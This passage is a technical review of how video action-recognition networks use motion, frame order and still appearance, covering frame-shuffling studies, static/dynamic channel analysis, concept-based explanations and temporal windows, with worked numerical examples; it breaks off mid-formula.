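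The final step is faithful by design because the contributions add up to the logit, apart from any constant term. Editing a weight also has a predictable effect. On videos with altered backgrounds, the classifier detected a relevant movement for "volleyball spiking" but gave it a weight of 0. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and caused one. The concept scores are less certain because all three kinds come from the same summary of the video, so an "object" score could partly respond to movement.

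DANCE is about as accurate as a classifier without concepts, scoring 87.5% compared with 88.4% on UCF-101 and 91.1% compared with 89.7% on KTH. But its explanations apply to DANCE's own classifier, not to the one it replaces. It also needs a visible body, so it suits Something-Something V2 poorly, where many clips show little more than hands and objects.

DANCE can detect the direction of a movement because each movement concept is a sequence of poses. When Lee and colleagues reversed a video of someone bowing, the model's prediction changed to "burpee", and the explanation showed movements like standing up. This is a single example, but the change makes sense.

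The training labels don't capture the order of separate movements. Each label records only whether a movement occurs anywhere in the video, so "lowering, then lifting" and "lifting, then lowering" have the same labels. The scores might still pick up some information about order from the video transformer, but the explanation has no concept that could express it. Adding a concept for every ordered pair would fix this, but 100 movements would need 9,900 more concepts, and many of those pairs would rarely occur in the training videos.

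## How much trained models rely on order, motion and still appearance

Researchers can also test a whole model by freezing or reordering the frames of every clip in a test set in the same way and measuring how far accuracy falls. The main studies of this kind on 3D convolutional and recurrent networks date from 2018 to 2022, and they compare architectures and datasets as well as single models.

A drop in accuracy does not explain a network's prediction for any one clip. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 clips correctly, and shuffling their frames reduces that to 60. Shuffling may have made 20 correct predictions wrong, or it may have made 30 wrong and corrected 10 others. A clip may also keep its predicted label while the probability of that label falls from 0.95 to 0.40. When the predicted label changes, the drop in accuracy does not show which frames mattered, or whether the cause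 was the lost order, the lost motion or the sudden jumps between frames.

Shuffling the frames of only the test clips measures what a trained network depends on, but the shuffled clips are unlike its training data. Shuffling the training clips too avoids that mismatch, but it tests a new network instead of the original one, as does retraining on masked clips.

### Removing motion without freezing the clip

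Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, measured how much C3D depends on motion. They trained it on UCF101 and on Kinetics-400, then replaced each 16-frame test clip with 16 copies of one of its frames. Accuracy on single clips fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics.

Lost motion is only one possible cause. C3D had processed almost no frozen clips in training, and the one remaining frame may not have shown the object or pose that identified the action. Huang and colleagues tried to remove these two other causes separately.

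For the first, they trained a generator, a network that turns one, two, four or eight frames into a full 16-frame clip. They trained it without class labels to match the activations that the real clip produces at several layers of C3D, so the generated clip doesn't have to look like the real one. This generator recovered more accuracy than one trained to reproduce the pixels.

For the second, they added a frame selector. It passes each candidate frame through the generator and C3D, and keeps the frame that produces C3D's highest confidence score for any class, whether or not that class is correct.

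| What C3D receives | Accuracy lost on UCF101 | Accuracy lost on Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, repeated | 25 points | 15 points |
| One frame, extended by the generator | 9 points | about 9 points |
| The selected frame, extended by the generator | 6 points | 5 points |

On UCF101, most of the original drop came from the unnatural input. On Kinetics, the choice of frame mattered nearly as much as the unnatural input. For example, the selector could avoid an empty stretch of ice in the middle of a skating clip.

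The smaller losses of 6 and 5 points estimate how much more C3D gained from the real motion than from motion the generator could plausibly infer from a still frame. Given a picture of someone juggling, for example, the generator adds movement around the person, and C3D may need that movement to recognise juggling. The smaller losses therefore don't show that C3D hardly uses motion.

The selector never receives the true label, and it would choose the same frame if the candidates came in a different order, so it does not add information about the clip's motion. But it does use what C3D has learned about the classes, and it chooses from many frames. The result is therefore the accuracy for the most convincing frame, which is higher than for a typical one.

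Huang and colleagues also tried an "oracle" selector that does use the true label. It counts a clip as correct if any candidate frame leads to the right answer. This inflates accuracy, just as Price and Damen's removal of frames by their value for the true class does. With one frame per clip, the oracle beat the original C3D by 11 points on Kinetics. No visible feature of the chosen frames explained their success, and Huang and colleagues suspect an effect related to adversarial examples. They call this selector a cheat and exclude it from their main result.

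The oracle result also casts doubt on their interpretation of the main result, which treats the remaining loss as an upper bound on the effect of motion. By the same reasoning, the oracle would put the bound on Kinetics at minus 11 points, which makes no sense. Selecting frames can correct mistakes unrelated to motion, and these gains hide some of the loss from missing motion. The selector without labels can also do this on a smaller scale, so the bounds of 6 and 5 points may be too low.

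Per-class results are more useful for judging an explanation. In about 40% of UCF101 classes and 35% of Kinetics classes, accuracy on the selected and extended frame was within one percentage point of accuracy on the real clip. The real motion mattered least for walking a dog and playing paintball, and most for push-ups and juggling, even though the generator and selector had already raised accuracy on the latter two by 25 and 17 points respectively. An explanation of "walking a dog" is therefore more suspect if it stresses the walking than if it stresses the dog.

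Four of the 16 frames, extended by the generator, were enough to match the original accuracy on both datasets. This is weak evidence of how much a model relies on order, because four frames in sequence can still show which of two events came first.

### Classes that people cannot recognise from shuffled frames

If a network loses no accuracy on shuffled clips, either the classes do not require order or the network never learned to use it. Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Only Time Can Tell* (2019 preprint, revised and published in 2021) by testing people first.

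Twenty annotators watched 15 to 30 videos from each class of Kinetics-400 and the first version of Something-Something, some in the original order and some shuffled. Shuffled video is unpleasant to watch, and people see the wrong movement in it, so the researchers turned the video into a slide show by showing successive frames alternately on the left and right halves of the screen. For each video, the annotators chose from a list of 5 to 15 related classes, such as different kinds of cooking.

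A class counted as temporal if people recognised more than 70% of its normal videos and their accuracy was lower on the shuffled ones by more than 40 percentage points for Kinetics or 60 for Something-Something. The researchers also included classes that people often confused with these. This gave 50 temporal classes, 32 from Kinetics and 18 from Something-Something, with 35,045 videos in total. Ski jumping had the largest drop in accuracy on Kinetics, at 73 points. Accuracy on playing cards, which people confused with shuffling cards, dropped by 67 points.

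Most classes in both datasets remained recognizable after their frames were shuffled, including many in Something-Something, whose designers had tried to make objects uninformative. The number of recognizable classes depends on the options offered, though. Ski jumping is hard to tell from other kinds of skiing, but a single frame would easily distinguish it from cooking.

"Temporal" here covers both motion and order, because the slide show removes both. Recognizing "Moving something towards the camera" requires only the direction of one movement. "Lifting something up completely, then letting it drop down" has two stages, and the test does not show whether people needed to know which came first to recognize it.

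For comparison, the researchers drew 50 static classes at random from those where shuffling made little difference. The lists in the preprint by Sevilla-Lara and colleagues have some inconsistencies. One Something-Something class, in which someone lifts one end of an object and lets it drop, appears in both lists. Yawning is in the static list, although they describe yawning and sneezing as hard to tell apart without temporal information.

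The researchers then subtracted each network's accuracy on the static classes from its accuracy on the temporal ones. With colour frames as input, the difference was 1.1 points for a 2D network that treats frames separately, 3.6 for I3D, 4.2 for R(2+1)D and 5.2 for R3D, a 3D residual network. With optical flow as input, the difference was between 6.3 and 9.5 points for all four networks, including the 2D one, because flow already contains the motion between frames.

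I3D had the highest overall accuracy on colour frames, at 57.4%, but the smallest difference of the three networks with convolutions over time. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues suggest this is because I3D's filters started out as image filters, which favour static classes. That is plausible, but I3D also differs from the other two in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Their training experiment is more informative about explanations because it keeps the architecture fixed. They trained one R(2+1)D network on 40 of the temporal classes and another on 40 of the static classes. They then retrained only the last layer of each network on the ten classes left over from each set. The two networks did about equally well on the new static classes, but the one trained on temporal classes did much better on the new temporal classes.

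Shuffling test clips also hurt the network with temporal training far more. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues show this only in a chart, without exact figures, but the direction of the difference is clear whether they shuffled whole videos or single clips. How sensitive a 3D network is to shuffling therefore depends on what it learned to classify, so its architecture alone is not enough to infer that an explanation of its predictions should involve motion or order. People and networks may also need temporal information for different classes.

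### Static and dynamic channels

Accuracy reflects only the final label. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) examines the channels in each layer of the network. A channel is the output of one filter, and the paper averages it over all positions in the clip to get a single number.

They call information static if a single frame contains it, and dynamic if it takes several frames. To measure the two, they built pairs of clips that share one kind of information and differ in the other:

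- In a static pair, both clips have the same frames, but in a different random order.
- In a dynamic pair, both clips show the same video in its original order, but redrawn in two artistic styles, which changes colours and textures.

If a channel gives similar values for the two clips in static pairs, shuffling hardly affects it, and if it does so in dynamic pairs, it hardly depends on colour and texture. Kowal and colleagues measured this similarity as a correlation across many pairs. They classed a channel as static if its correlation was above 0.5 only for static pairs, dynamic if only for dynamic pairs, joint if for both, and residual if for neither.

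For a whole layer, they converted the correlations into percentages:

share of factor F = exp(S_F) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(S_identical)]

Here S is the average correlation over the layer's channels. The printed formula has a sum, but the paper gives S a value of 1 for pairs of identical clips, which requires an average. If, for example, S is 0.9 for static pairs and 0.4 for dynamic pairs, the shares are 37% static and 22% dynamic, and the remaining 41% belongs to the identical pairs.

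If both correlations lie between 0 and 1, each share must be between 15.5% and 42.2%, so a difference of a few percentage points can be substantial. A layer with "20% dynamic units" does not have dynamic information in a fifth of its channels.

Nearly all single-stream networks trained on Kinetics-400 were strongly static. I3D had about the same dynamic share as C2D, a 2D convolutional network used for comparison, so its filters over time had added little information that shuffling the frames could disrupt. SlowFast was less static. It runs two 3D networks side by side, a slow one that takes few frames and a fast one that takes many, and passes information from the fast one to the slow one. The fast branch had many dynamic channels, and connecting it to the slow branch raised the slow branch's dynamic share by 3.3 points as early as the second of five stages.

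The training data also mattered. The table gives the last-layer shares for each SlowFast branch trained alone. Diving48 is a dataset of competitive dives in 48 classes, designed so that still appearance would not reveal the class. The figures for Something-Something V2 changed in an extended version of the study, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022).

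| Training data | Dynamic share, slow branch | Dynamic share, fast branch | Static share, slow branch | Static share, fast branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.9% |
| Diving48 | 23.1% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 27.3% |
| Something-Something V2, first version | 28.2% | 31.6% | 30.7% | 21.9% |
| Something-Something V2, extended version | 23.6% | 28.5% | 32.6% | 23.0% |

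Kowal and colleagues conclude that Something-Something V2 is a better test of dynamic information than Diving48. The revised figures weaken this conclusion for the slow branch, where the two datasets are now nearly equal.

The correlations can also be calculated from the percentages. For the slow branch, the correlation for dynamic pairs is 0.37 or 0.38 on all three datasets, while the correlation for static pairs falls from 0.95 on Kinetics to 0.77 on Diving48 and 0.70 on Something-Something V2. Training on Something-Something V2 thus made this network's channels more sensitive to shuffling, but no less dependent on colour and texture.

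A separate experiment, in which Kowal and colleagues trained and tested both branches on shuffled frames, supports the conclusion about the datasets. Accuracy fell much further on Something-Something V2 than on Diving48 or Kinetics, so those two datasets are easier to learn without order or smooth motion.

A channel could count as "dynamic" without using time, for example by responding to the outline of a cup, because redrawing a video leaves its shapes in place. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this in the extended version and say that static and dynamic factors cannot be fully separated, because movement reveals an object's outline. Shuffling is also ambiguous, since it destroys both motion and the order of longer events. The comparison of action classifiers included no recurrent network.

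The extended version adds that most models reach their final balance of static and dynamic information in the first half of training. It also introduces StaticDropout, which identifies the static channels during training and switches them off every few iterations. The network encoded more dynamic information as StaticDropout switched off more channels.

*SemanticMoments* (2026) describes I3D and SlowFast as attempts to separate appearance from motion. It represents motion by statistics of a network's features over time, without any training. If the features are computed from each frame separately, these statistics don't depend on frame order, so two videos can match in this kind of "motion" even if their events happen in the opposite order.

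### Moving dots and hidden divers

In *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021) tested whether recurrent networks depend less on still appearance than 3D convolutional ones. They trained a ConvLSTM, a 3D convolutional network and the video transformer TimeSformer from scratch, then tested all three on clips with a changed appearance.

Their first dataset, Temporal Shape, consists of 20-frame clips in which a small object traces a circle, line, arc, spiral or rectangle. The traced shape is the class, and no single frame reveals it. The object is a dot of two or five pixels, or a handwritten digit, and in the hardest version the digit moves over a noisy background. Each network had three layers, with 2 to 48 units per layer, and the researchers ran each size five times.

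After training on the small dot, the 3D network was usually the most accurate on new clips of the same kind and on the larger dot, but the ConvLSTM was more accurate on digits. All three networks failed on digits with a noisy background. After training on the noisy clips, TimeSformer generalized best to the other versions.

The ConvLSTM's advantage on digits may partly reflect its size. The ConvLSTM and the 3D network each had about 1,500 parameters with 2 units per layer, but with 48 units per layer the ConvLSTM had 433,000 and the 3D network had 157,000.

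The shapes in Temporal Shape can also be identified without knowing the order of the frames. Overlaying all 20 frames of a circle clip produces a circle of dots, whatever order the frames are in, so a network could identify the shape from the dots' positions alone. The dataset tests whether a network can combine many frames. Adding pairs such as clockwise and anticlockwise circles would make it a test of direction too.

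In the second experiment, Broomé and colleagues trained the networks on ordinary Diving48 clips of real dives and altered only the test clips. One version kept the diver and blurred everything else. Another kept the background and covered the diver with a plain box. A network that had learned the dives should do well on the first and no better than chance, about 2%, on the second, so the ratio of background-only accuracy to diver-only accuracy should be low.

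To make the comparison fair, the researchers stopped training the models at matching accuracy on ordinary validation clips. The ConvLSTM had 14.3 million parameters in every experiment, while the other networks varied.

| What the networks had in common | Validation accuracy | 3D network | ConvLSTM | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers of 128 units | 30% | 1.01 | 0.965 | 1.27 |
| Four layers of 128 units | 35% | 1.06 | 0.919 | 1.24 |
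| Four layers of 128 units | 38.3% | 1.09 | 0.669 | 1.13 |
| Accuracy only | 50.07% | 0.815 | 0.586 | – |
| About 14 million parameters | 30% | 0.824 | 0.973 | 0.864 |
| About 14 million parameters | 35% | 0.777 | 0.919 | 0.972 |
| About 14 million parameters | 40% | 0.737 | 0.776 | – |
| About 14 million parameters | 45% | 0.713 | 0.653 | – |

The best-known result is at 50.07% accuracy, where the ConvLSTM's ratio was 0.586 and the 3D network's was 0.815. But the 3D network had 23.3 million parameters in that comparison. With matched parameter counts, the 3D network had the better ratio at 30%, 35% and 40% accuracy, and the ConvLSTM did better only at 45%.

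Size alone does not explain the pattern. The four-layer 3D network, the smallest model in the study at 10.6 million parameters, had the worst ratios of the three 3D networks. The 14-million-parameter version had six layers, so depth may have mattered more. The ConvLSTM's ratio fell from about 0.97 to 0.59 as its accuracy rose from 30% to 50%, a bigger change than most of the differences between architectures.

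The background-only results were more consistent than the ratio. In all eight experiments, the ConvLSTM kept less of its accuracy than the 3D network when only the background was left. With matched parameters, it no longer had the higher ratio because it also did worse on the diver-only clips. At 40% validation accuracy, for example, it scored about 6% on backgrounds and 7% on divers, against 8% and 10% for the 3D network. This is fair evidence that this ConvLSTM relied less on the background, but not that it recognised the dives better.

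Those percentages are low for every network. Even at 50% validation accuracy, both networks scored only about 12% on the diver-only clips, although these showed the whole dive. The networks mostly failed on the altered clips, evidently because these were so unlike the training data, and comparing such small percentages is risky.

The background-only clips may also carry information about the diver's movement, because the plain box that hides the diver moves with them and changes shape as they tuck or stretch. A network could use that motion to score above chance, just as it could follow a patch that covers a moving cup.

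Broomé and colleagues also looked at the networks' mistakes. Each dive has four attributes: takeoff, somersaults, twists and flight position. For 20 clips from four classes, they collected each network's wrong labels for the two versions with a visible diver. The ConvLSTM's wrong labels shared 57% of their attributes with the true class, compared with 44% for the 3D network and 33% for TimeSformer. This suggests that the ConvLSTM had learned more about the dives themselves, though 20 clips is a small sample.

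None of these tests changed the order of the frames, so a network that relies on the diver may still be using a single revealing pose. When Mänttäri and colleagues reversed whole clips, I3D and their recurrent model, a ConvLSTM, lost about the same share of their F1 scores, so neither was clearly more sensitive to the direction of time.

An earlier test, in *Video Time* (2018), favoured the 3D network. Networks had to pick the true last frame of a UCF101 video from five candidates. C3D chose correctly 51.9% of the time, more often than an LSTM, while choosing by frame similarity was correct 24.2% of the time. *Video Time* attributes C3D's lead to its filters over space and time, which can specialise in finding the most similar continuation. So which architecture handles time better depends partly on the task.

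### Event stages in a recurrent hidden state

Researchers can also look for order in a recurrent network's hidden state, which summarises the clip so far after each frame. *Temporal Reasoning in Videos using Convolutional Gated Recurrent Units* (Dwibedi, Sermanet and Tompson, 2018) examined the hidden states of a ConvGRU, a gated recurrent unit with convolutions in place of matrix products. The ConvGRU processed features from an image network, and its final hidden state determined the class.

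On the first version of Something-Something, the ConvGRU reached 43.7% accuracy on the validation set. An ordinary gated recurrent unit reached 35.4%, and averaging the features over space and time reached 20.5%. On Kinetics-400, averaging did slightly better than the ConvGRU, with 71.5% against 70.0%.

The contrast fits the idea that recurrence helps when order matters, but order cannot account for all of the 23-point gain on Something-Something. The ConvGRU also has extra layers to train, and it keeps the layout of the image, which averaging discards. The ordinary recurrent unit doesn't keep the layout either, so its 15-point lead over averaging is a better guide to the effect of order. Shuffling the frames for each network would show how much of that lead depends on frame order.

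Dwibedi and colleagues examined what the hidden state contained by matching each frame of a video to the frame with the most similar hidden state in other videos of the same predicted class. For "opening something", closed boxes matched closed drawers and books early in the video, and open boxes matched open drawers and books later. For "pulling something from right to left", the matches followed the object's position as it moved across the picture. The image features fed into the ConvGRU did not produce such matches.

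On Kinetics, the same frame was often the best match for every frame of a video. The hidden state apparently encoded the action early and hardly changed afterwards.

These examples show that the hidden state tracks the stage an action has reached. It is less clear whether it also records the events that led there, because an open drawer looks open in the current frame whatever came before. A stricter test would compare two clips that begin differently but end with the same few frames, such as one of a drawer that someone has just opened and one of a drawer that was open all along. If the hidden states differ at the end, the network has kept information about the earlier events. Dwibedi and colleagues report only selected examples, without a measurement over the dataset.

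### Testing concepts

Another approach measures how strongly a concept that people can recognise, such as a swinging tennis racket, affects a model's prediction of a class. Researchers record a layer's activations for example clips of the concept and for random clips, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

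The next step is to take a clip of the class and compute the gradient of the class's logit at the same layer. If the gradient is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the logit. The concept's score is the share of the class's clips with a positive dot product. If 24 of 30 clips have one, the score is 0.8.

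In *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied this to R3D and I3D without choosing the concepts by hand. They cut videos into supervoxels, regions that extend over space and time, and grouped similar ones within each class. For "bending back", the top-scoring groups showed mainly the body and the bending movement.

To check the scores, they added or removed groups in order of importance, using ten classes from Kinetics-700, a larger version of Kinetics-400.

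| Network and order of groups | Accuracy with five groups added | Accuracy with five groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| R3D, highest scores first | 46.7% | 24.4% |
| R3D, random | 41.3% | 28.1% |
| R3D, lowest scores first | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| I3D, highest scores first | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| I3D, random | 56.7% | 44.0% |
| I3D, lowest scores first | 55.8% | 46.3% |

The top groups did only two to five percentage points better than random ones. For I3D, adding just the top group did slightly worse than adding a random one. The scores therefore contain some information about what these networks use, but less than the striking examples suggest. Since each supervoxel contains both an object and its movement, the scores also can't separate content from motion.

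Saha and colleagues made that separation by testing each concept in two versions. The still version repeated one picture of a tennis player, racket or ball. The moving version followed the same player or racket through a video. They used 25 to 30 clips per concept and 30 videos of "playing tennis", and tested three layers of a video transformer.

The still and moving versions had similar scores in the early layers, but in the last layer the moving version accounted for nearly all of the score when the two competed directly. Random clips had some weight in that layer when the competing concepts were still pictures, but almost none when they were moving ones.

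This is a promising design, but it covers only one class and one network, which is neither recurrent nor 3D convolutional. The still concepts are frozen clips, which were probably rare in the network's training data, so the last layer may separate normal video from frozen video as much as moving rackets from still ones. The moving clips also ran only forwards. Adding reversed copies as a third version would show whether the direction of the swing matters, and the method could be applied to R3D or a ConvLSTM without changing the network.

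## Explaining predictions that depend on long sequences of actions

A prediction can depend on a long stretch of video in two ways. To recognize "lifting something up completely, then letting it drop down", a network may have to connect the start of a single action with its end a few seconds later. To recognize that someone is making an omelette, it may have to connect separate actions minutes apart, such as whisking the eggs and folding the omelette. A network that can connect the start and end of one action may still be unable to connect two separate actions.

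*PIC* (Hussein, Gavves and Smeulders, 2020) describes making coffee as an activity that can take ten minutes and consists of short actions, such as taking a cup and pouring milk, in no strict order. A common test for such activities is Breakfast, a set of 1,712 cooking videos that last 2.3 minutes on average and contain about five actions each. Sixteen frames spread evenly over a video of that length are almost nine seconds apart, too far to show most movements. Models for long videos therefore often process many short clips and combine the results. How they combine them determines whether the order of the actions can affect the prediction.

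### Averaging the scores of separate clips

The simplest way to combine clips is to average their class scores. Fan and colleagues note in their 2022 study that models trained on neighbouring frames usually need the average of 10 to 30 clips to do well. If f(cᵢ) is the class score of clip i, the score of a video with N clips is

F = [f(c₁) + f(c₂) + … + f(c_N)] / N

Suppose the clips show whisking, pouring and frying, and their scores for "omelette" are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The video's score is their average, 0.4. Reordering the clips doesn't change this average, so the score is 0.4 for all six orders. The score's content part, which is the average over all orders, is also 0.4, and its order part is 0.

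If a model processes each clip separately and then averages the clip scores or takes the highest, the order of the clips cannot affect its prediction. This follows from the model's design, so no experiment is needed to establish it. It also applies to a recurrent network that resets its hidden state between clips. An explanation that such a model chose "omelette" because the whisking came in an earlier clip than the frying must therefore be wrong.

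The order of frames within a clip can still matter. The result also applies only to swapping whole clips, and events rarely fit into clips exactly. If the first event lasts 60 frames and each clip has 16, the fourth clip contains the last 12 frames of that event and the first 4 of the next. Swapping the two events changes this clip's contents, so the score may change slightly even though the model never compares the events.

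In *Concepts in Motion*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) created artificial sequences in five classes that differ in the order of their values, such as rising, falling and U-shaped patterns. A classifier that averaged over time was 35.5% accurate on both the original and shuffled sequences. This is above the 20% expected by chance, probably because some patterns also differ in their average values.

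### Adding a recurrent layer or a temporal module

A recurrent layer can make the order of clips matter by carrying a hidden state from one clip to the next. If the state simply fades, later clips just get more weight, but a gated layer could let a clip of frying affect the prediction only if a clip of whisking came first.

Another option is a convolution over the sequence of clip features. Suppose one feature indicates whether the egg is cooked, and its values over four clips are 0, 0, 1, 1. A filter with weights −1 and +1 outputs 0, 1, 0. With the clips in reverse order, it outputs 0, −1, 0. If the model sets negative outputs to zero before averaging, the averages are 1/3 and 0. Without that step, the outputs would add up to the last value minus the first, so swapping the two middle clips would not change the score.

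Some temporal modules are designed to ignore order. Hussein and colleagues designed PIC as a stack of four layers that processes features from a network such as I3D. Each layer compares the time steps in a short window with a set of learned patterns and keeps only the best match for each pattern, so the order of the steps within a window makes no difference. The order of the windows can still affect later layers. It therefore helps to check which of a model's operations could make its predictions depend on order before looking for that effect in an explanation.

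A 3D network can also learn an order that its task does not require. In *Video BagNet*, Strafforello, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial videos in which a digit makes two successive movements. The pair of movements determined the class, but each pair always appeared in the same order during training. In the main test, the researchers swapped the movements in about half of the videos.

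A standard 3D residual network with a temporal receptive field of 217 frames had an accuracy of about 66%. A network would get this result by classifying the unswapped half correctly and guessing among the three classes for the rest. A version with a receptive field of only 9 frames scored above 98.5%. The movements lasted 16, 32 or 64 frames, so most 9-frame windows contained only one movement.

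Strafforello and colleagues then trained the networks from scratch on MultiTHUMOS, a set of 400 sports videos with every action labelled. The mean average precision was 30.2% for the 9-frame version, 22.5% for the standard network and 12.6% for a version limited to single frames. On this small dataset, the networks benefited from brief motion but not from a long temporal receptive field. Even if an explanation shows that a network used the order of actions, the network may simply have memorised the usual order in its training videos.

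### How far apart the connected frames are

Fan and colleagues measured how widely a network connects frames within a single action. The networks they studied produce a separate prediction for each input frame and then average them. To get a prediction per frame from I3D, they removed its pooling over time, which also improved its accuracy.

They used contrastive relevance propagation to trace each frame's prediction back to all the input frames. This gives a table in which entry aᵢⱼ is the relevance of frame j to the prediction made at frame i. For each row i, they found the shortest run of consecutive frames that includes frame i and contains at least 97.5% of the row's relevance.

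Suppose the row for frame 4 of an eight-frame clip is 0, 0.1, 1.4, 6.0, 2.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0. The total is 10, so the values in the window must sum to at least 9.75. Frames 3 to 6 sum to 9.8, and no shorter window reaches 9.75, so the window length is 4. The researchers averaged these lengths over all frames of a clip, giving more weight to frames with higher logits.

They compared I3D with SlowFast and with TAM2D, a 2D network with added modules that pass information between neighbouring frames. All the networks in the table have 50 layers, and the frames span the whole video. The table's frame counts for SlowFast include only the slow branch, which dominated the network's predictions.

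| Network | Input frames | Accuracy, Kinetics-400 | Mean window, Kinetics-400 | Accuracy, Something-Something V2 | Mean window, Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 8 | 69.6% | 5.5 frames | 58.9% | 6.5 frames |
| TAM2D | 8 | 70.5% | 4.2 frames | 60.2% | 6.0 frames |
| SlowFast | 8 | 68.9% | 3.7 frames | – | – |
| I3D | 16 | 72.5% | 6.6 frames | 62.2% | 8.2 frames |
| TAM2D | 16 | 73.1% | 4.9 frames | 63.0% | 7.3 frames |
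| SlowFast | 16 | – | – | 59.2% | 4.6 frames |

The windows were longer on Something-Something V2 than on Kinetics. On a third dataset, a reduced version of Moments in Time, the 16-frame TAM2D's window fell in between, at 6.2 frames.

Increasing I3D's input from 8 to 32 frames on Kinetics widened its window only from about 5.5 to 7.5 frames. The 32 frames cover the same video, so they are closer together. In a ten-second video, 5.5 of 8 frames cover about 7 seconds, while 7.5 of 32 frames cover little more than 2 seconds. With the larger input, I3D therefore connected frames over a shorter part of the action.

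Window length and accuracy were almost uncorrelated across 15 models trained on reduced versions of the two main datasets. Widening the filters of a 16-frame TAM2D from 3 to 7 time steps lengthened its window from 8.0 to 13.4 frames on the reduced Something-Something V2, while its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 68.1%. Adding layers lengthened the window by less than half a frame.

Classes that people had called temporal in the study by Sevilla-Lara and colleagues did not need longer windows than static ones. I3D's average window was between 7.7 and 8.2 frames for most Something-Something V2 classes. The network may still have processed the two kinds of class differently, because an eight-frame window could supply the direction of a movement for one class and several views of an object for another.

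The method also has the weaknesses of relevance propagation with positive weights, whose results can depend more on a network's structure than on what it has learned. The strong effect of filter length would fit this, but the difference between the datasets shows that training mattered too. Measuring the windows of untrained copies of the networks would help separate the effects of structure and training.

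### Checking the windows

Fan and colleagues also checked the windows by changing the input. For example, to make the prediction at frame 7 depend only on frames 4 to 11, they replaced all earlier frames with copies of frame 4 and all later frames with copies of frame 11. They kept only the prediction for frame 7, repeated the process for each of the remaining frames with its own window, and averaged the results.

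For models that took 16 or 32 frames, accuracy levelled off with windows of about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something V2. When the researchers instead gave each frame the window that relevance propagation had found for it, accuracy matched that of fixed windows of similar length. These accuracy results are stronger evidence than the relevance scores alone, because they measure how well the network performs without the more distant frames.

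Averaging may explain why such short windows are enough. If the model averages 16 predictions from different parts of the video, each prediction can rely on nearby frames while the average still covers the whole action. To test this, the researchers retrained 16-frame TAM2D models on Something-Something V2, taking the output from one frame or from the average of two, four or eight. The windows became longer as fewer frames contributed to the output, so the network can learn longer connections when it relies less on averaging.

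This makes the usual model behave much like one that processes clips separately, so swapping two long events should barely change its score. The effect isn't exactly zero, because the windows overlap and leave out up to 2.5% of the relevance.

Fan and colleagues point out that they studied single actions, not dependence across several actions in a video. Their results don't show whether a model trained on recipes could learn to connect whisking with frying.

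### What goes wrong in longer videos

Knab and colleagues divided the videos in the Breakfast dataset into 32-frame windows, with an average of 65 windows per video. If a recurrent layer keeps 90% of its state at each window, only 0.12% of the first window's contribution remains after the next 64 windows. Ismail and colleagues showed that gradients can fade in the same way even when the network did use the early evidence.

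Perturbation methods have a different problem, which is that there are too many perturbations to test. Sixty-five windows have about 4 × 10¹⁹ subsets and 8 × 10⁹⁰ orders. Random sampling can cover only a tiny fraction of these and may miss the few that distinguish one event from another.

Neighbouring frames are also more redundant in a long video, because a single event can fill many windows. If an egg fries for 40 seconds, removing any two of those seconds may leave the score unchanged.

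Treating each event as one unit, as suggested earlier for short clips, helps with all of these problems except the fading. But most videos have no marked event boundaries, and actions can overlap, as when someone starts heating the pan while still whisking the eggs.

### Grouping frames into events

The way shots are grouped can change their Shapley values even when the model and the video stay the same. Suppose a model scores "fried egg" as 1 if the video contains a shot of someone cracking an egg and at least one of two shots of it frying, and as 0 otherwise. If the three shots are separate players, the cracking shot has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each frying shot has 1/6. If the two frying shots form one group, the value of the cracking shot falls to 1/2 and the group gets the other 1/2.

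Grouping shots can also lower an action's share. If the model needs both frying shots and the cracking shot, each of the three gets 1/3, so frying gets 2/3 in total. If the two frying shots form one group, frying gets only 1/2. Both results are valid because they divide the score among different sets of players.

Groups also determine which effects of order an explanation can reveal. If the cracking and the frying are in the same group, moving that group never changes which comes first, so their order appears to have no effect even if the prediction depends on it. If the groups are very small, though, shuffling them breaks up individual movements.

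One can choose groups by position in time, by changes in the video, or by their effect on the model. TimeSHAP, for example, merges old events whose combined effect is small.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a sequence into segments. It tested them with four kinds of classifier on five datasets of sensor readings, body positions and starlight, none of which were video. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method of dividing the sequence did. Segments of equal length usually did as well as or better than segments that followed changes in the data.

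Equal segments are therefore a sensible starting point for video, but they may be a poor final choice. The study judged explanations by changing individual time points and did not test whether a segment matched a meaningful event. Dividing a recipe into equal segments could split the pouring in half and join one part to the whisking. Rerunning the explanation with shifted boundaries, or with twice as many segments, would show which conclusions depend on the division.

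Papadeas and colleagues also found that dividing each segment's share by its length usually improved the scores for single time points, especially when the segments were uneven. Suppose a 40-frame event has a share of 0.4 and a 5-frame event has a share of 0.2. The long event matters more overall, but each of its frames gets 0.01, while each frame of the short event gets 0.04. Comparing whole events therefore requires the undivided shares.

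Grouping may also make explanations more stable. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups both time steps and related measurements in time series. Its explanations changed less than KernelSHAP's across different sets of background data used to replace missing values. That stability is useful, but it could also come from groups too coarse to show a real difference.

### When a concept contributes

Knab and colleagues' classifier, MoTIF, explains a long video through concepts such as "bread" and "paddle". It is transformer-based and uses neither recurrence nor 3D convolution in its temporal part. It divides the video into windows, and a fixed image or video encoder measures how well each window matches each concept. Attention then combines each concept's own values across windows.

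A linear classifier turns the concept values in each window t into a class score sₜ. The model combines these scores by

F = τ · log Σₜ exp(sₜ / τ)

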